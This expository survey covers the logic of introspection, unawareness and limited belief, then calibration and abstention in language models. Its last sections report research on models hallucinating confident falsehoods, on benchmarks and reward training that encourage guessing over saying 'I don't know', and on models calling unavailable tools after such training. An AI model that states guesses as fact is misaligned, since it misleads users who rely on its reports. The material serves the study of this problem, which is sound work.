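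The counterexample has a real state r and two auxiliary states, s and t. At r the agent considers all three states possible, at s only s, and at t only t. At r and s, the agent is unaware of every event that contains s but not t, and aware of all other events. At t it is aware of every event.

Take E = {s}, so that U(E) = {r, s}. At r the agent does not know E, and it does not know that it doesn't, since s is open and in s it would know E. It is also unaware of {r, s}, which contains s but not t, so AU introspection holds at r. It does not know that it is unaware of E, because t is open. All three conditions therefore hold at r, and necessitation holds throughout. KU introspection fails at s, where only s is open and the agent knows that it is unaware of E. K(U(E)) is therefore {s} rather than empty, so step 3 of the proof fails.

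They argue that one has to include a state like s, strange as it may seem. By AU introspection and plausibility, an unaware agent does not know that it does not know that it is unaware. Not knowing something is usually represented by leaving open a state where it is false, and here that must be a state in which the agent *does* know that it is unaware. Imposing KU introspection everywhere excludes such states. *Uncommon Knowledge* adds that an agent knows any condition true in every state, knows that it knows it, and so on without limit. Even an agent that has never thought of E would then know that if it is unaware of E, it is unaware of being so.

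They then prove a triviality result of their own that applies to a single state. It assumes that anyone aware of ¬p is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both parts. Suppose the agent is aware of E. E equals E ∩ Ω, so the agent is aware of Ω, and hence of its negation, the empty set. The empty set equals its own intersection with any event F, so the agent is aware of F.

Fritz and Lederman respond that "aware" has at least three meanings: attending to something, having the concepts needed to think of it, and being able to process it. Inspector Gregory has every concept he needs to think of the dog's silence, but he does not attend to it until Sherlock Holmes mentions it. Someone who has never come across computers cannot wonder about their price, however hard he concentrates. Fritz and Lederman argue that in some of these senses, someone can be aware of a conjunction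 without being aware of its parts. This seems least convincing when awareness means having the concepts, since it is hard to see how anyone could grasp "p and q" without grasping q. Their defence therefore works better for the inspector than for people who lack the idea.

### Lists of formulas and layers of states

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already proposed another solution in 1988. They kept the set of open worlds and added an awareness operator A, where Ap is true at a world if p is on the agent's list of formulas at that world. They call ordinary knowledge *implicit* knowledge. *Explicit* knowledge is implicit knowledge of a formula on the list, written Kp ∧ Ap.

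*Unawareness* (Schipper 2014) illustrates this with a firm's owner and a possible buyer. The firm's shares are worth $100. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would reduce their value by $20, and the buyer has thought of an innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither knows whether their own event will happen, and neither has thought of the other's. There are four worlds, all open to both people. The owner's list contains the formulas about the lawsuit, and the buyer's contains those about the innovation.

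The owner does not explicitly know that the innovation will happen. He also does not explicitly know that he doesn't know this, because nothing about the innovation is on his list. So negative introspection fails for explicit knowledge, although it still holds for implicit knowledge. He does explicitly know that he does not know whether the lawsuit will happen.

A list can contain any formulas, so the method can also represent a person who is aware of a simple formula but not of a complicated equivalent, which was part of its original purpose. Schipper criticizes the notion of implicit knowledge, writing that implicitly knowing something one is unaware of is as if Newton claimed to know the theory of relativity but unfortunately not to be aware of it. The model also represents an outsider's point of view, since showing it to the buyer would tell her about the lawsuit. Schipper concedes that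 his criticism is not entirely fair to a theory designed for the wider problem of logical omniscience.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single set of states with several, in layers. For the firm there are four:

- The top layer has four states, which settle both the lawsuit and the innovation.
- One middle layer has two states, which settle only the lawsuit.
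- Another middle layer has two states, which settle only the innovation.
- The bottom layer has one state, which settles neither.

At every state in the top layer, the owner considers possible exactly the two states in the lawsuit layer, so he is uncertain about the lawsuit. He is unaware of the innovation because "the innovation happens" is neither true nor false in that layer, and neither is "I do not know whether the innovation happens". He therefore knows neither statement, as plausibility requires. In the lawsuit layer, the buyer considers possible only states in the bottom layer, so the owner knows that she is unaware of the lawsuit, and he does not attribute any thoughts about the innovation to her either.

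The theorem does not apply, because ¬K(U(E)) is no longer true in every state. It is true only in states whose layer can express E, so the owner can fail to know it while knowing everything that is true in all states of every layer.

Galanis (2007), in *Unawareness of Theorems*, uses Holmes and Watson to explain a further problem with relations between layers. Holmes knows that the dog did not bark, and infers that there was no intruder. Watson has considered the possibility of an intruder but not the barking. Heifetz and colleagues require an agent's knowledge to carry over to lower layers, so Watson, in his layer, would correctly conclude that Holmes knows there was no intruder, although he cannot conceive of any way for Holmes to have found out. Galanis drops this requirement, so in his model Watson concludes that Holmes doesn't know.

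Watson's trouble is also a failure of autoepistemic reasoning. "If there had been an intruder, the dog would have barked" has the same form as "if I had an older brother, I would know it". Watson had the same evidence as Holmes, the dog's silence, but an agent can draw a conclusion from an absence only if it has thought of what is absent.

### An ideal agent

The introspection axioms are usually defended as describing an ideal agent rather than a real person. Moore's agent is ideally rational by stipulation, and Hintikka defended the KK principle in the same way. Critics objected that animals and small children know things without having a concept of knowledge, and Hintikka could answer that this concerns the everyday notion of knowledge, not his strong one. But he then argued against the strong notion too. It requires evidence that makes further inquiry pointless, which he saw as a "discussion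 stopper", and he thought philosophers and scientists should not want such a concept of knowledge.

The defence works best for belief. If the man with the second set of books were perfectly reflective, he would notice that he does not trust his brother, so it makes sense to count his failure as a lapse in rationality. Clara, however, could reflect for ever without discovering the new timetable. To satisfy negative introspection for knowledge, she would have to be right about the world whenever she thought she knew something, and rationality cannot ensure that. The axiom fits an agent whose sources never mislead it, such as a processor in a computer network that "knows" whatever its memory guarantees. For other agents, the ideal of rationality supports negative introspection only for belief, which is how autoepistemic logic uses the axiom.

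Better eyes would narrow Magoo's margin for error, but the argument needs only some margin, however small. To escape it by idealisation, the agent must be able to distinguish any two states that differ at all. That is a strange demand to make of someone judging trees, but a natural one for a program whose beliefs are a stored list, because a sentence is either on the list or not. The defence therefore depends on how the agent stores its beliefs, and it doesn't extend to people, whose beliefs come and go by degrees.

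Unawareness is the hardest case to idealise away. Dekel and colleagues mention a doctor who, fifty years earlier, was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. She was not irrational, and more careful reasoning from her beliefs would not have led her to the idea. An agent that satisfies negative introspection for every proposition must have every proposition in mind, which is a condition on its vocabulary. The designer of an airport database can meet this condition by deciding in advance which questions the database covers, but no one can meet it for medicine.

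The success of an idealised model does not show that its assumptions are true. Greco argued that the social sciences rely on models in which people have common knowledge, that these models depend on the KK principle, and that this counts against philosophical theories that deny the principle. Lederman replies in *Uncommon Knowledge* that such models are illuminating because they leave out the messy facts of psychology, so their popularity cannot refute an argument about those facts. Likewise, the success of S5 and stable sets does not show that real agents satisfy their assumptions.

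A restricted axiom is still defensible: if the agent is aware of p and does not believe p, it believes that it does not believe p. In Schipper's example, the owner satisfies a version of this axiom for the lawsuit but violates the unrestricted axiom for the innovation. Moore's argument about his brother still works under the restriction, because anyone who asks whether he has an older brother is aware of the question. But the restriction does affect the closed-world assumption, which applies ¬Bp → ¬p to every atom at once. An agent can apply that rule only to atoms it has thought of, and it may have missed some without any way to tell.

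## Limits set by computation and self-reference

An agent that has every relevant proposition in mind still has to work out which of them it believes. In the logics of Moore and Levesque, it believes everything that follows from its premises, so a single proof of p establishes Bp. To establish ¬Bp, it has to show that no proof of p exists. Suppose Moore's premises were a long list of sentences about his relatives. Even if "I have an older brother" were not on the list, he might still believe it, because it could follow from two sentences that were, such as "my parents had a son called Tom" and "Tom was at school when I was born".

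In propositional logic, one can show that p does not follow from the premises by finding a world where they are true and p is false. Checking such a world is quick, but finding one may require searching through 2ⁿ worlds for n atoms, and no known method is fast in every case. The class *NP* consists of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

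### A search inside a search

Deciding whether a set of premises has a stable expansion seems harder still. Each guess in Niemelä's guess-and-check procedure has to pass tests of whether one formula follows from others, and each such test is about as hard as any problem in NP.

Problems with this structure form the class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, one level above NP. A program could solve them quickly if it always guessed well and could consult an oracle that instantly answered any question in NP. A problem is *complete* for the class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated quickly into it. Deciding whether an expansion exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ. Creignou, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Autoepistemic Logic*, credit Niemelä's procedure for showing that the problem belongs to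 the class and Georg Gottlob for proving that it is complete.

Gottlob started from questions of this kind: can we fix the truth values of some atoms so that a formula ψ is true whatever the values of the others? Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the atoms we may fix. He translated the question into these premises:

- Bxᵢ ↔ xᵢ, for each xᵢ
- Bψ

Taken alone, Bxᵢ ↔ xᵢ has two expansions, one in which the agent believes xᵢ and one in which it believes ¬xᵢ. An expansion of all these premises therefore amounts to a choice of values for the x's. The last premise requires the agent to believe ψ but gives it no information about the world, so ψ must follow from the chosen values alone. This means the premises have an expansion exactly when the answer to the original question is yes.

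For example, let x be the atom whose value we may fix and y the other atom. If ψ is x ∨ y, there is an expansion in which the agent believes x, and hence ψ, without knowing whether y is true. If ψ is x ↔ y, there is none, because neither value of x guarantees ψ.

The premise Bx ↔ x lets a belief support itself, but the problem is just as hard without self-support. Creignou and colleagues replace each such premise with the pair x ∨ Bx′ and x′ ∨ Bx, where x′ is a new atom standing for "x is false". These are the office assistant's premises in another form, and the complexity stays the same. Thomas and Vollmer report the same complexity for Reiter's default logic, which excludes self-supporting beliefs. The problem becomes easier if the premises use fewer connectives. It drops to the level of NP if they use only "or", and a program can solve it quickly if they use only "and".

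Reasoning in Levesque's logic is just as hard. Gottlob's result applies to it because Oφ can be true exactly when φ has a stable expansion. In *On the decidability and complexity of reasoning about only knowing*, Rosati (2000) proved that deciding whether a formula can be true is no harder when it combines B and O freely. His algorithm first tries to make the formula true while treating every statement of the form Oφ as false. If that fails, it guesses which of the B and O statements in the formula are true, works out what the agent would then know about the world, and checks that the guess is correct for an agent with exactly this knowledge. Reasoning about Halpern and Moses's minimal knowledge is harder, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few researchers expect.

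Reasoning takes less computation when φ is objective, because only one W then satisfies Oφ and there is no expansion to guess. A program can decide whether an agent that only knows φ believes ψ, even if ψ is about the agent's beliefs, with a number of calls to the NP oracle that grows only logarithmically with the size of φ and ψ. It is therefore easier to answer questions about the gaps in a database than to reason from premises that refer to those gaps. Rosati extended the logarithmic bound to any φ that consists of an objective part and a subjective part joined by one "and" or "or". This includes the older-brother premise, which is equivalent to ¬p ∨ Bp, but not the office assistant's pair.

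### When no program can list what is missing

Once the language contains "some" and "every", the difficulty is no longer only a matter of time. A program can list everything that follows from a set of first-order premises by generating all possible proofs, shortest first. But no program can list everything that does *not* follow:

1. Suppose that a second program could list the non-consequences.
2. Run both programs together. Any formula must eventually appear on one of the lists.
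3. We could therefore decide, for every formula, whether it follows from the premises.
4. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that for some premises, including basic laws of arithmetic, no program can decide this. So the second program does not exist.

Searching finite worlds for one where the premises are true and p is false cannot always show that p does not follow, because some premises are true only in infinite worlds. For example, suppose there is at least one event, every event has an earlier one, no event is earlier than itself, and if one event is earlier than a second and the second is earlier than a third, then the first is earlier than the third. These statements can all be true only if there are infinitely many events.

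With such premises, no program could generate all of the ideal agent's beliefs of the form ¬Bp. Morbini and Schubert consider this a basic flaw in the logics as accounts of introspection, since people can tell almost instantly what they know. They add that the logic of only knowing has the same flaw, since no program can list its unprovable formulas either.

Rosati solves this by restricting the language. If the objective formulas come from a decidable part of first-order logic, the whole logic remains decidable after adding B and O, provided that neither operator occurs within the scope of a quantifier. With this restriction, the agent can no longer express "there is a teacher whom I do not believe to be a teacher", the kind of ignorance that Levesque wanted to represent.

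### Agents that miss some consequences

These results all concern an agent with *logical omniscience*, which believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Such an agent would know whether the first player in chess can force a win as soon as it learned the rules. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) observe in *A computational model of belief* that people talk about their own knowledge differently. Most people who correctly say that twelve is not prime will claim to have known it all along, even if they had never considered the question. But if they have to work out whether 97 is prime, they will say only that they know it now.

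A *closure condition* requires an agent that has or lacks certain beliefs to have certain others. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* treats questions about a reasoning process as questions about which closure conditions hold. Logical omniscience is the strongest such condition on beliefs about the world, and each of the following proposals weakens it or the conditions on introspection.

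In 1984 Levesque separated *implicit* belief, which is whatever follows from an agent's beliefs, from *explicit* belief, which is what the agent actively holds to be true. He modelled explicit belief with *situations*, which are like possible worlds except that an atom may be true, false, both or neither. An agent that explicitly believes p and ¬p ∨ q need not explicitly believe q, because both beliefs are true in a situation where p is both true and false and q is not true. In that situation, ¬p makes the second belief true. Using situations makes explicit belief easier to compute, but it removes obvious inferences along with hard ones. Kaplan and Schubert object that someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog, and that many logics of explicit belief cannot predict this.

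Konolige's *deduction model* (1986) gives each agent a set of basic beliefs and a set of inference rules. The agent believes everything it can derive with those rules. The rules need not be complete, so an agent may have the rule it needs for Fido but lack those it needs for chess. Each rule derives a belief from other beliefs, and the *absence* of a belief cannot serve as a premise. Kaplan and Schubert point out that an agent in this model therefore cannot have negative introspection, so the model cannot represent Moore's step from not believing that he has a brother to ¬Bp.

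Lakemeyer, Levesque and their colleagues later graded belief by the effort it takes. At level 0 the agent draws only simple inferences, such as q from p ∨ q and ¬p. At level 1 it may also consider separate cases once, at level 2 twice, and so on. Take an agent with these premises:

- p ∨ q
- p → r
- q → r

Suppose an agent knows that p or q is true and that each implies r, and its level limits how much it can reason by cases. At level 0 it does not believe r, because it knows neither p nor q. At level 1 it considers the case where p is true and the case where q is true, finds r in both, and believes r. Christoph Schwering built a reasoning program on these ideas in 2017 and tested it on Sudoku and Minesweeper. At any fixed level, a program can always decide what the agent believes, even in first-order logic. However, the agent misses any conclusion that requires more cases than its level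 allows, and each additional level takes more time to compute.

Moyzes's weaker stable sets relax the conditions on introspection, so the agent need not have a belief about every gap in its beliefs. This makes its self-knowledge more realistic, but it must still believe the consequences of what it believes. With weaker negative introspection, the agent may also no longer have the premise ¬Bp, which the older-brother argument needs.

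### Belief as the answer to a quick query

Kaplan and Schubert define belief through computation. Their agent has a *belief machine* with two functions. TELL takes the machine's current state and a new sentence and returns the next state. ASK takes a state and a sentence and must always finish, returning yes or no. The agent believes p if ASK returns yes for p. The theory does not prescribe how the machine works, so the machine may use diagrams or specialised methods as well as logical rules.

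In Morbini and Schubert's EPILOG, the quick search of memory, which they call a self-query, serves as ASK. They propose limiting the kinds of inference the query may use rather than stopping an ordinary proof search after a fixed time, because a time limit would make it hard to predict what another agent with the same machinery believes. The first five rows of the table describe their procedure, and the rest come from Kaplan and Schubert's general analysis.

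| Closure condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that believes φ does not believe ¬φ | kept | the query tries to prove both and cannot succeed for both |
| It believes φ exactly when it believes ¬¬φ | kept | the program cancels double negations first |
| It believes φ ∧ ψ exactly when it believes φ and believes ψ | kept | the program queries each part separately, with full effort |
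| The order of the parts in φ ∧ ψ or φ ∨ ψ makes no difference | kept | the program treats all the parts alike |
| An agent that believes φ believes φ ∨ ψ | kept | success with either part is enough |
| It believes every theorem of logic | given up | no reasonable machine can do this for first-order logic |
| An agent that believes φ and φ → ψ believes ψ | not guaranteed | a machine can ensure this only by being limited elsewhere, for instance by rejecting sentences with quantifiers |
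| An agent that does not believe φ believes ¬Bφ | possible | when the query for φ returns no, the query for ¬Bφ can return yes |

Negative introspection is now easy to compute, but it interferes with reasoning about others. Kaplan and Schubert want an agent to be able to predict what Bob believes by telling a fresh copy of the machine what the agent knows Bob believes, then querying the copy. Suppose Alice knows that Bob believes p. She tells the copy only p, so it returns yes for "I do not believe q", and she concludes that Bob believes that he does not believe q. But Bob may also have learned q. As in the prediction about Tweety, Alice needed to know that p was *all* Bob believed.

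The agent also learns less from a quick answer. "I do not know p" means only that a short search did not find p, and p may still follow from what the agent has stored. Completeness assumptions are therefore harder to satisfy. In Morbini and Schubert's example, most educated people can work out that 28 is the sum of its proper divisors but don't know it. If they reasoned "if that were true, I would know it", they would wrongly conclude that it is false. A logically omniscient agent with enough arithmetic could safely reason this way.

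People can sometimes also tell that more thought would not help. Asked whether Bill Clinton is sitting right now, they don't know, and they know they could not work it out. Morbini and Schubert suggest two sources for this judgment. People quickly run out of ideas when they try to plan a way of finding out, and they know that facts like somebody's posture change too unpredictably to infer. Neither source proves that the answer doesn't follow from their beliefs, so the judgment is a well-founded guess about the result of a search they never carry out.

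### Sentences about the agent's own beliefs

The remaining limit would affect even an ideal agent with unlimited time. In the logics of Moore and Levesque, B is an operator that attaches to a formula, as ¬ does. One could instead make belief a predicate that applies to the names of sentences, as "is long" applies to a sentence in quotation marks. This is attractive because it allows general statements such as "everything Ann believes is true".

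Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a theory with basic arithmetic can name its own sentences by numbering them. By a method derived from his, for any predicate K of sentences there is a sentence δ for which arithmetic proves

δ ↔ ¬K(δ).

If K means "the agent knows", δ amounts to "the agent does not know this sentence". In 1960 the philosophers David Kaplan (not the Kaplan of the belief machine) and Richard Montague, who were analysing the surprise examination, derived a contradiction from three assumptions:

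- If the agent knows δ, then δ is true.
- The agent knows the previous assumption.
- The agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, including basic arithmetic.

The proof of this result, the *knower paradox*, is short:

1. Suppose the agent knows δ. Then δ is true. But δ is equivalent to "the agent does not know δ", which contradicts the supposition. So the agent does not know δ.
2. That conclusion is equivalent to δ, so δ is true. We have proved δ from the first assumption and arithmetic.
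3. The agent knows the first assumption and arithmetic, so it knows δ, which contradicts step 1.

Montague generalised the result in 1963 and concluded that treating necessity as a predicate of sentences would mean giving up most of modal logic.

Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that theories of belief face the same problem, even though beliefs can be false. His agent believes the truths of logic and basic arithmetic, believes the consequences of its beliefs, and has positive introspection. It also believes, for each sentence φ, that if it believes φ then φ is true. Now let δ be a sentence equivalent to ¬B(δ).

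1. The agent believes B(δ) → δ. It also believes δ → ¬B(δ), by arithmetic. Together these imply ¬B(δ), so it believes ¬B(δ).
2. Since ¬B(δ) is equivalent to δ, it believes δ.
3. By positive introspection, it believes B(δ).
4. It now believes both B(δ) and ¬B(δ), and therefore believes everything.

Thomason's principles also describe Moore's agent, which believes Bφ → φ for every φ. Moore's logic remains consistent because none of its formulas can refer to itself. Bφ is always longer than φ, so no formula φ is the same as ¬Bφ, and one can evaluate any formula by starting with its smallest parts. Levesque's definition of truth works the same way.

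One can still write p ↔ ¬Bp in Moore's logic with an ordinary atom p, but this premise has no expansion. If the agent believes p, the formula is true only where p is false, and if it does not believe p, the formula is true only where p is true, so each case contradicts its own assumption about what the agent believes. An agent can avoid the problem by not accepting the premise. When belief is a predicate, however, the corresponding sentence is a theorem of arithmetic, so the agent can't reject it.

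Treating belief as a predicate also affects self-supporting beliefs. In Moore's logic, a gambler whose only premise is "if I believe that the grey will win, it will win" may remain ignorant of whether it will. Suppose instead that belief is a predicate, and that he meets, and believes he meets, all of Thomason's conditions except the belief that all his beliefs are true. By a theorem that Martin Löb proved about provability in 1955, he must then believe that the grey will win. In general, he can believe "if I believe p, then p" only when he already believes p.

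Moore's belief operator avoids these problems but does not allow general statements about belief. An agent can consider any particular belief, but no formula in Moore's logic expresses "at least one of my beliefs is false".

An agent with a quick self-query can also keep its beliefs about itself accurate, because it need not believe everything that follows from its beliefs. Suppose that it can name its own sentences, that arithmetic proves δ equivalent to ¬B(δ), and that its query for δ returns no. Then the agent does not believe δ, so δ is true. If the agent has negative introspection, it believes ¬B(δ), and δ follows by the equivalence. Its beliefs about itself remain accurate only as long as it does not infer δ.

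## Calibration and abstention in language models

The agents described so far have a definite set of beliefs. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, does not. It stores neither a list of sentences nor a set of worlds W, so nobody can open it up and read off whether Bp is true. Researchers measure three other things:

- *Token probabilities.* A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a multiple-choice question ends with "Answer:", the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" show how strongly the model favours each option.
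- *Stated confidence.* One can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, and it replies with a number or a phrase such as "almost certain".
- *The choice to answer or abstain.* The model can decline a question with "I don't know" or similar words. Abstention differs from refusing a dangerous request, where the model may well have the answer.

In the logics, the formula Bp covers what the agent believes, what it would report and what it can reason from. In language models, measurements of these three can disagree. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested four models and found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between confidence computed from token probabilities and the confidence the models stated.

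Token probabilities are hard to use when the answer is free text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and its probability is split among them. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues addressed this by having the model propose an answer, asking it whether that answer is true, and measuring the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False". *P(True)* is the share of their combined probability that goes to "True", so if "True" gets 0.6 and "False" gets 0.2, P(True) is 0.75. Kadavath's group also trained a component to estimate *P(IK)*, the probability that the model knows the answer, before it proposes one. Later researchers cite the work as evidence that a model's replies and its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) both carry information about whether its statements are true. P(True) is still a standard tool in experiments in 2026.

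### Calibration

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are right, and so on. To measure the *expected calibration error*, researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

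| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12. The model is overconfident when it is most sure and slightly underconfident when it is least sure.

A low calibration error is not enough to make confidence useful. The model got 61 answers right, so if it had given a confidence of 0.61 every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped anyone decide which answers to trust. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant confidence scores 0.5, perfect separation scores 1, and the model in the table scores about 0.62.

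Calibration also differs from introspection. An agent in the belief logic KD45 is never wrong about its own beliefs, but it may be wrong about the world. If it often is, it is badly calibrated, however well it introspects. A calibrated agent also makes mistakes, but at a rate that matches its confidence, so when it is 90% sure, it is wrong one time in ten.

A language model's calibration can get worse during training. Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict text and then *post-train* it to be a helpful assistant, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred responses. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured the change in four families of small open models. Overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy)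 rose by 0.093 from the stage where a model learns to imitate example answers to the stage where it learns from human or machine preferences, while accuracy hardly changed.

Most of this damage seems to be a matter of scale. *Temperature scaling* divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. After this correction, Moon found little difference in calibration error between the stages, and AUROC had barely changed. Kadavath's group had found in 2022 that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature. Preference training thus inflates a model's confidence without removing much of the information about which answers are right.

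### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. Let c be the probability that the model's answer is right.

1. The expected score for answering is c − (1−c) × t/(1−t).
2. Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, that is, when c > (1−c) × t/(1−t).
3. Multiplying both sides by 1−t gives c − ct > t − ct.
4. Adding ct to both sides leaves c > t.

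So the penalty sets a threshold t, and a model that maximises its score answers exactly when its probability of being right exceeds t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

Giving 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer produces the same threshold, because answering earns c on average and abstaining earns t.

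The rule works only if the model applies the threshold to an accurate probability. At t = 0.75, the model from the calibration example answers the 50 questions where its stated confidence is 90%. It gets 35 right and 15 wrong and scores 35 − 45 = −10, which is worse than abstaining from every question. At t = 0.5, it answers the first two groups and scores 53 − 27 = 26, more than the 22 points it would get by answering all 100 questions.

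At t = 0 a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, so guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. Most tests of language models use this rule.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, originate in pretraining and persist because of how models are graded. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

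The argument about pretraining compares producing statements with judging them. Let F be the set of plausible falsehoods and V the set of plausible valid statements, with |F| and |V| the number of each. One can use any language model as a judge by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|F|. Now test this judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements drawn from the training text and half falsehoods picked at random from F. If the training text contains no errors, then

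error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − |V|/|F| − δ.

Here δ is the gap between the model and the training text in how much probability each gives to the statements that the judge counts as valid. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because it rewards a model for matching the text. The proof is short:

1. Half the test is valid and half is false, so twice the judge's error rate is the share of valid text it rejects plus the share of F it accepts.
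2. The model gives each falsehood that the judge accepts a probability above 1/|F|. The share of F that it accepts is therefore at most the probability that the model produces one of those falsehoods.
3. The share of valid text that it rejects is at most δ more than the probability that the model produces a rejected statement. Such a statement is either a falsehood or valid, and the valid ones, with probability at most 1/|F| each, add up to at most |V|/|F|.
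4. Adding these shows that twice the judge's error rate is at most the model's own error rate plus |V|/|F| and δ.

If a birthday never occurs in the training text, the judge can do little better than chance at telling the true date from the 364 false ones, so the model's error rate on such statements is close to 1. Kalai and colleagues also derive a bound that needs no judge. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If 200 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings were of species she has seen only once, her next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version of this bound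 that doesn't involve questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 days represents its ignorance quite accurately. The falsehood appears when the model picks one date and states it as fact. The agent in Moore's logic believes only what is true in every world of W, whereas a pretrained model in effect reports what is true in one world picked at random from W.

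A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The bound allows this because such a model doesn't match the training text, so its δ is large. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain.

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, which include tests of science, mathematics and programming, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may mark it below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual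 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

Their remedy is an *open rubric*, which means stating the penalty in the question itself. They want the established benchmarks to adopt it, because a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh the scores that developers compete on.

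### How far the incentive argument reaches

The bound for pretrained models rests on explicit assumptions. The result about facts that appear once in the training data assumes that each fact is arbitrary, so no other fact helps to predict it. Many real errors concern matters that a model could have worked out, and for these, the bound applies only to the extent that the judge errs.

Nobody disputes that a guess beats a blank under accuracy grading, but the argument about grading is an inference about how developers behave, and it has weaker support. In the journal version's experiment, Kalai and colleagues had a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so the method scored worse under accuracy grading, but it scored better under open rubrics at every penalty. The experiment shows which behaviour each scoring method rewards,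 but not that developers who trained under open rubrics would end up with more honest models. GPT-5-mini is some evidence against the strong version of the argument, since OpenAI released it even though it abstains often and accuracy grading penalised it for that.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, accepts that benchmarks need reform but thinks reform is not enough. He notes that training for honesty has narrowed the gap while the main benchmarks still give no credit for declining to answer. He also reports the best evidence that rewards shape guessing during training, which comes from Yin and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train models on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct numbers. The models then became more likely to call software tools that were not available, although the training had involved no tools.

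Ravikumar thinks reform is insufficient because of a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. It covers any system that, if it answers one wording of a question correctly, also answers every equivalent wording correctly. If such a system always answers, it must give infinitely many false answers on certain classes of problem, including some in basic arithmetic. It can avoid this only by in effect computing when to say "I don't know". Like Church and Turing's result in the previous section, the theorem concerns what any program can do. Ravikumar doesn't claim that current models are consistent enough for the theorem to apply to them, so it describes a limit on ideal systems and explains little about why today's models get birthdays wrong.

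### Does confidence govern abstention?

A model might abstain because a question looks difficult or contains certain words, regardless of its own confidence. Kumaran's group designed a four-phase experiment to test this. They rewrote SimpleQA questions as multiple-choice questions with four options and gave 1,000 of them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

In the first phase, the models had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded their confidence from token probabilities and, separately, their stated confidence. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. In the second phase, when it could also abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and answered 13.4% incorrectly. Its first-phase confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or features of its wording did. It was equally likely to answer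 or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

This caution raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered only from 63.7% to 69.1%, and the model lost more than half its right answers. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 1, GPT-4o would have scored about 27 points per hundred questions by answering everything and about 17 by abstaining as it did. The instructions partly explain the caution, because they falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option and added that it was better to be safe than sorry.

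In the third phase, the researchers tested causation by finding a direction in Gemma's activations that separated high-confidence from low-confidence cases, then adding or subtracting it while the model ran. The abstention rate was 66.5% when they pushed toward low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed toward high confidence. This is strong evidence that something along that direction controls abstention, though perhaps not that it is confidence in the answer alone. They built the direction from the difference between the model's confidence in its best option and its confidence in abstaining, so moving the activations along it was bound to affect abstention to some extent.

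In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold literally. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers reworded the instructions.

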